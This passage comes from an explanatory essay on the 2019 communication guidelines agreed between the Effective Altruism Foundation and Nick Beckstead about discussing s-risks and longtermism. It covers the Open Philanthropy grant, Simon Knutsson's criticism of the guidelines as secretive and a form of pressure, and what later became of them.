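They make four recommendations for all public communication, from scholarly papers to personal blogs. The first is to avoid leading readers to contemplate causing extinction. Authors should preferably write about practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing how bad the future could be overall, and should consider how others might garble their ideas when repeating them. Researchers could still share riskier texts privately. The second is to be more balanced than academic norms require, by including some of the best arguments against suffering-focused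 views and, where appropriate, mentioning how widely effective altruists accept those arguments. The third is to promote cooperation and compromise, and the fourth is to describe suffering graphically only when the point requires it.

A checklist suggests imagining the "least sophisticated reader" and asking people with different values for comments. EAF was also working on a new definition of s-risks that would cover only the worst scenarios. Under that definition, a flourishing galaxy where one in a million beings is in torment might no longer count as an s-risk.

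In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Nick Beckstead asks something similar of the other camp. He was then the programme officer for effective altruism at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker. He wrote in response to EAF's guidelines, and the two sides sent out their documents at the same time.

| | EAF's guidelines | Beckstead's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
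| **Intended authors** | People writing about suffering-focused ethics or s-risks | Mainly organisations writing about longtermism and existential risk |
| **The future** | Prefer practical ways to reduce s-risks to accounts of how bad things could be | Acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives |
| **Disputed values** | Include strong arguments against suffering-focused views | State any assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject |
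| **If cooperation and honesty conflict** | Choose honesty | Choose promoting the truth |

Beckstead wants longtermists to avoid suggesting that they care only about extinction, or that the future is sure to be nearly ideal if humanity survives. He suggests mentioning bad outcomes from AI conflict or flawed cultures, and ways to improve the future other than preventing extinction. If their case depends on the value of creating many happy generations, or on future lives being good on average, he wants them to say so. He also thinks anyone writing a major work should consider asking someone who knows the s-risk perspective, such as Vollmer or Gloor, for comments.

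EAF cared especially about the request that longtermists discuss ways to prevent astronomical harms. Beckstead recommends this only if the author is comfortable with it, thinks it could plausibly help, and also follows EAF's guidelines, and if the audience is likely to be receptive.

Five organisations endorsed Beckstead's document: the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. Bostrom, Ord, Shulman and the philosopher Will MacAskill endorsed it individually. The endorsers included many of the most influential longtermists of the time, but their endorsements don't show that any of them went on to write differently.

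Both documents are fairly clear about honesty. EAF tells authors that they can report opposing views without endorsing them and need not distort their own. Beckstead adds that nobody should cite work they think undeserving or treat an idea as more plausible than they believe it is. The honesty rule is less helpful for deciding what to leave out, since an author can omit a pessimistic view without lying.

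Both documents also contain nearly the same rejection of violence. People who commit or advocate clear and severe violations of common-sense ethics that involve violence, even for a good cause, are unwelcome in the community. Beckstead gave the example of robbing a bank at gunpoint for charity as a clear violation, whereas stealing a laptop for charity is wrong but not covered by the rule because it isn't violent. Vollmer and colleagues knew of no actual cases, but asked people to tell Vollmer about anyone who advocated such acts or seriously considered them. Merely considering or discussing them would not be grounds for exclusion.

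### What EAF got in return

EAF expected more trust from other groups, regular retreats with leading alignment researchers, and better access to donors and talent. In its review of 2019, it cited the 80,000 Hours job board and earlier edits to a separate article, "The Long-Term Future", as examples of how popular material could represent s-risks better. It also expected the guidelines to increase interest from major funders, including Open Philanthropy, which gave it $1 million that year.

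The most concrete results were three research workshops in 2019, in Berlin, the San Francisco Bay Area and near London. The Bay Area workshop in May brought together 21 researchers in AI safety and strategy, including people from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and said attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These are EAF's own figures, and people who choose to attend a workshop are likely to be well disposed towards it. The workshops also can't be attributed entirely to the guidelines, because EAF had announced a workshop on this subject in its plans for 2019 before it wrote them.

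According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, conversations at one workshop inspired Adrian Hutter of Google Zurich to write a paper on how AI systems learn to play games against opponents whose inner workings they can see. The pandemic prevented workshops in 2020, but staff gave talks at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and several research institutes. EAF had said that the two camps hardly collaborated before 2018, so these workshops and talks were a real change, although growing interest in AI safety may have helped.

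EAF had promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020, but its successor postponed the review. After talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, it extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Annual Report 2021*. It had done less work on the project than it wanted to and planned a more thorough effort for the following year.

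## Was the cooperation with longtermists fair and open?

EAF and Beckstead did not publish their guidelines at first, and most outsiders probably heard about them from a critic, Simon Knutsson. He was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University and had worked as a researcher at FRI. His academic papers dealt with the kind of pessimistic views that EAF wanted people to promote less. In *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them*, Knutsson (2019) described the two guideline documents as a private effort to influence what people write about ethics.

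EAF first drafted its guidelines in March 2019. On 18 July Stefan Torges, one of its executive directors, sent Knutsson both documents. That month, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million, and Beckstead was one of two people who investigated the grant. Knutsson objected to the guidelines and on 29 July proposed that FRI remove him from its website. His essay appeared on 16 October, and in December EAF decided to publish the guidelines.

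### The grant

Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that the grant would support some of EAF's research and general operations over two years. It shared the aim of preventing suffering, but thought such speculative work could be counterproductive unless EAF communicated it carefully. It had therefore "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date", although it was unreservedly positive about some projects. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to focus more on objectives that different value systems share.

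So the funder was open about wanting to influence how EAF approached the long-term future. It did not mention the guidelines, or that one of its two investigators had written half of them. EAF's staff reviewed this statement before it went online, so either side could have added the information. The grant came to $500,000 a year, about half of EAF's budget for 2020.

### Knutsson's charges

The most serious charge is that EAF put pressure on academics. Its guidelines covered scholarly publications, and Torges told Knutsson in writing that EAF would now promote pessimism about the future less. On 26 July Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of "The World Destruction Argument", a paper that a journal had already accepted. Critics of negative utilitarianism, roughly the view that only reducing suffering matters, often object that it would justify destroying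 the world. Knutsson's paper raises a similar objection to classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and suffering. That theory would seem to require killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings if doing so raised the total.

Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the matter. But the September version of the guidelines by Vollmer and colleagues links to the paper, apparently as an example of writing that draws attention to the option of destroying the world.

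Other parts of this charge rest on Knutsson's memory or understanding of conversations. He says EAF told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. He also understood from Torges that the guidelines bound anyone EAF employed or funded. If so, they would have applied to recipients of EAF's own grants, which totaled about $221,000 in 2019.

Knutsson describes two further incidents. He had told Torges about a seminar where a philosophy professor planned to argue that extinction might be good overall, and Torges then contacted the professor. Knutsson does not know what Torges said, and thinks a warning about violent readers would have been fine. In September, Vollmer told Knutsson about speaking to someone who was about to post on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, about killing and replacing everyone. Vollmer said he might have discouraged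 the post if it had used the "world destruction" framing. The post went up and quoted Knutsson's paper. A young academic might find it hard to ignore such suggestions from an organisation that hands out grants, though none of this amounts to censorship.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research centre at Oxford, shared Knutsson's view that academics shouldn't sign up to such rules. Torges asked if he could tell "Nick", presumably Beckstead, that Knutsson was uncomfortable endorsing the guidelines as an academic, "similar to GPI's reservations". EAF had named GPI among the organisations that Beckstead hoped to influence, but GPI did not endorse his document.

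Knutsson also objected to the reading list. EAF suggested that writers cite Beckstead's dissertation and works by Shulman, Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord, among others, for views opposed to its own. These five had all written or endorsed the other set of guidelines. This looks bad, especially as Beckstead was investigating the grant, but a list of works defending opposing views will naturally include people who hold them. EAF also let writers choose their own sources. Beckstead suggested that longtermists cite Tomasik on cooperation, but he recommended FRI's main papers on s-risks only as background reading.

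The Effective Altruism Foundation itself cited the grant as an example of the interest from funders that it expected the guidelines to bring. Open Philanthropy endorsed Beckstead's document, and one of its employees handled requests to share it, so it was more than a personal project. Beckstead also wrote the examples of violent and non-violent wrongdoing that appear in EAF's text.

None of these documents shows that the grant depended on the guidelines. The only evidence that it did is Knutsson's impression, from a conversation with an EAF manager, that the grant "might not have been made" without them. Knutsson also suggests that Beckstead may have used the money to spread his own moral views and suppress competing ones, but this is a guess about motive. It is at least as likely that Open Philanthropy feared EAF's writing could do harm and felt able to support EAF once EAF had addressed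 the concern. But part of what worried the funder was how EAF presented an opinion about ethics, so even this innocent explanation involves a funder influencing which moral views people hear.

Knutsson doubts that fear of violence was the whole reason, because Beckstead, Ord and others had promoted utilitarian ideas that can also seem to justify killing for a greater good. Beckstead's guidelines partly address this doubt, since they reject violence in nearly the same words as EAF's and recommend ideas that discourage extremism. But EAF asked its side to say less about how bad the future might be, and Beckstead didn't ask longtermists to say less about how valuable it might be.

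The charge of secrecy has the best support. Recipients of both documents had to ask permission before passing them on, and Beckstead wrote that his was not meant for publication. Yet EAF claimed to strive for "full transparency", and Open Philanthropy called openness a core value. Knutsson also suspected that EAF had softened its text after he complained in July. He no longer had access to the earlier version, and EAF would not give it to him.

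The essay also has weaknesses. Knutsson did not ask the people he criticised for comment before publishing, explaining that he feared for his safety, lacked the time, and did not trust some of them to answer honestly. He also had to correct a mistake in an unrelated accusation about ghostwriting. But he carefully labels much of his suspicion as suspicion, and says he does not think anyone at EAF acted with malicious intentions.

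### The replies

After the essay appeared, Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on the guidelines, and whether Beckstead had influenced EAF's text. *E-mail exchange with the Open Philanthropy Project* (Knutsson, 2019) reports that a communications officer replied twice that the organisation had nothing to add to its published description of the grant. In *Message exchange with EAF*, Knutsson (2019) reports that Torges first said he could not share further information, and then that EAF was not interested in discussing the issue with Knutsson. Both accounts are paraphrases, because neither organisation told Knutsson whether he could publish its replies. He wrote to Beckstead in January 2020 and had no answer by the end of the month.

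A refusal to answer isn't an admission, since funders often keep conversations with grantees private, and by then Knutsson had publicly accused both organisations of troublesome behaviour. But if the true answer to the main question was "no", Open Philanthropy could have settled it by saying so.

EAF was more forthcoming in its year-end review, where it listed the guidelines among its mistakes, though it did not name Knutsson. It said that it had not asked for feedback as systematically as it should have, that some people in its network were unhappy with the result, and that it should have published the full text sooner. It had planned only a general update for the end of the year. EAF did not say in the review whether the grant had been conditional.

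### Was the exchange lopsided?

A reader of that review on the EA Forum raised a different objection. The reader had at first thought EAF made one-sided concessions in return for grants, and was pleased to learn that Beckstead had written guidelines too, but thought the exchange still looked uneven. EAF asked its side to emphasise moral uncertainty, cite arguments against its own values and tone down some of its arguments against the other side's. Beckstead asked longtermists to mention flawed futures and s-risks, which are also terrible by longtermist standards. In the reader's view, longtermists should already have cared about these, so mentioning them was hardly a concession.

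This is mostly right, although Beckstead also asked longtermists to state their disputed assumptions about value. But only EAF asked its authors to present the best arguments against their assumptions, which is harder than stating them. In his document, Beckstead also never mentions negative utilitarianism or the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one isn't good, though the reader had asked about both.

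Vollmer replied that the two documents were fairly similar, since both recommended acknowledging moral uncertainty and the other side's main arguments while being honest about one's own. He also thought balanced writing would persuade more people in effective altruism. EAF's workshops and early drafts had drawn much more engagement from the movement than its earlier essays on ethics, although he was less sure that the same approach would work elsewhere. He said that most people who gave feedback on the guidelines had liked them, and that EAF could drop them if they worked badly.

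A longtermist who expects happiness to outweigh suffering by a huge margin may not consider s-risks a practical priority, so discussing them takes some effort on behalf of others. That attention seems to support calling the exchange fair, but it doesn't show that the two sides gave up equal amounts.

The reader also asked whether people could still argue openly against working on extinction risks, or in favour of voluntary human extinction. Vollmer replied briefly that the first seemed fine and that the second might inspire riskier writing, depending on how the author framed it. So EAF was not asking its side to stop disagreeing with longtermists about where money should go.

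### Did both sides gain?

Tomasik never promised that bargains would be fair. Each side's share depends on its power, and Open Philanthropy had far more money than EAF. A lopsided deal can still be worthwhile by his standards if both sides do better than they would without it.

EAF thought it had benefited from the cooperation. Torges told Knutsson that EAF had already given input on important 80,000 Hours material and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and that Beckstead had invited people to the workshop in May. Even a few paragraphs in a popular book might reach more readers than all of FRI's essays. Longtermists, in turn, could expect less pessimism from the group best placed to spread it, and perhaps a lower risk of violence.

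It is harder to tell what the deal itself changed. Victoria could not be sure whether Paul would have given up meat without their agreement, and the same difficulty applies to both sides here. EAF already considered research more pressing than moral advocacy. Vollmer and colleagues also wrote that many of their recommendations would be worth following even without cooperation, because doing so would protect the group's reputation and attract talent and funding. Longtermists may therefore have given something in return for restraint that EAF would have shown anyway. The Forum reader's objection raises a similar doubt about what longtermists gave. The grant was the most tangible benefit to EAF, but neither organisation would say whether it was part of the deal.

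The people who gained were also not always the people who gave something up. EAF received the money and the invitations, while independent writers had to hold back. For someone who thinks the best way to reduce suffering is to change people's values, that arrangement could easily be a net loss. Vollmer and colleagues said they didn't presume to speak for everyone who prioritizes suffering. But unlike Victoria and Paul, who bargained only for themselves, they told readers that the other side's cooperation depended partly on what each reader did.

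Ord's friends also traded actions and kept their opinions. Paul stopped eating meat but did not have to change what he said about animals. Knutsson recalls, though he is unsure of the details, that Gloor and MacAskill once discussed a compromise in which effective altruists would treat suffering as two or three times as important as happiness. He does not know if they agreed on anything. Such a deal would be about what people say they believe, so others could no longer tell whether someone held a view because of the arguments or the deal.

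The guidelines did not go that far, since both required authors to put honesty first. But they did affect which arguments reached the public. Tomasik defended open persuasion because he thought good arguments leave listeners better informed. If two groups of philosophers agree to publish fewer good arguments for an unpopular view, they leave readers less informed without consulting them, whereas the public loses nothing when two lobby groups agree to stop smearing each other. Secrecy made this worse because readers could not correct for the missing arguments. It also prevented one of the benefits Tomasik saw in cooperation, which is that the norm becomes stronger when outsiders notice it.

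### What happened to the guidelines

In its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the Center on Long-Term Risk announced that it would keep to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022, but did not mention the new round of community feedback that Vollmer had said EAF would seek.

The timing is some evidence against the idea that EAF agreed to stay silent just to get the grant. Two years from July 2019 would have ended in mid-2021, and by the end of that year CLR relied mainly on another funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, but still kept to the guidelines. CLR may have hoped for more money from Open Philanthropy later, but it had also said from the start that the guidelines were useful in themselves.

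The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) mentions neither the guidelines nor the more thorough evaluation that CLR had planned for that year. It shows that CLR had become even more cautious. In 2019 EAF had still recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks, but CLR now considered it potentially harmful to draw attention to s-risks at all, and left much of its research unpublished for that reason. CLR accepted that its caution limited its outreach, and the number of people working with it grew only modestly.

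In the same review, CLR defined s-risks more narrowly, as EAF had planned in 2019, as scenarios in which a significant fraction of future beings are trapped in intense misery. Relations with longtermists seem to have remained good. CLR's fundraising appeal included praise from a researcher at Open Philanthropy and from Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares was glad that someone was doing CLR's job but thought CLR spent effort on obvious dead ends.

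The next annual review, by Clifton, who had become CLR's executive director in 2023, doesn't mention the guidelines either. The main people behind them had left the staff by then, Vollmer in 2020, though he later sat on the board, and Torges in 2023. Clifton stepped down in January 2025. According to *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton had become increasingly convinced that nobody can tell whether attempts to reduce s-risks will reduce suffering on balance. It is unclear whether the guidelines still apply, because there is no known record of a completed evaluation, of a decision to keep or drop them after 2022, or of any statement about them by CLR or its critics in 2025 or 2026.

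The Forum reader had also suggested that two organisations might work better than one, with EAF concentrating on s-risks and another group arguing for suffering-focused ethics. There is now a second organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, although it also works on s-risks. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) states that individual donors provide all of its money, so it has no large foundation to satisfy.

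Knutsson also continued to publish. In a later journal article, he argues that people should try to prevent extinction only in ways that at least do not increase s-risks. This is stricter than Gloor's proposal, which would accept some increase in s-risks in exchange for more work on reducing them.
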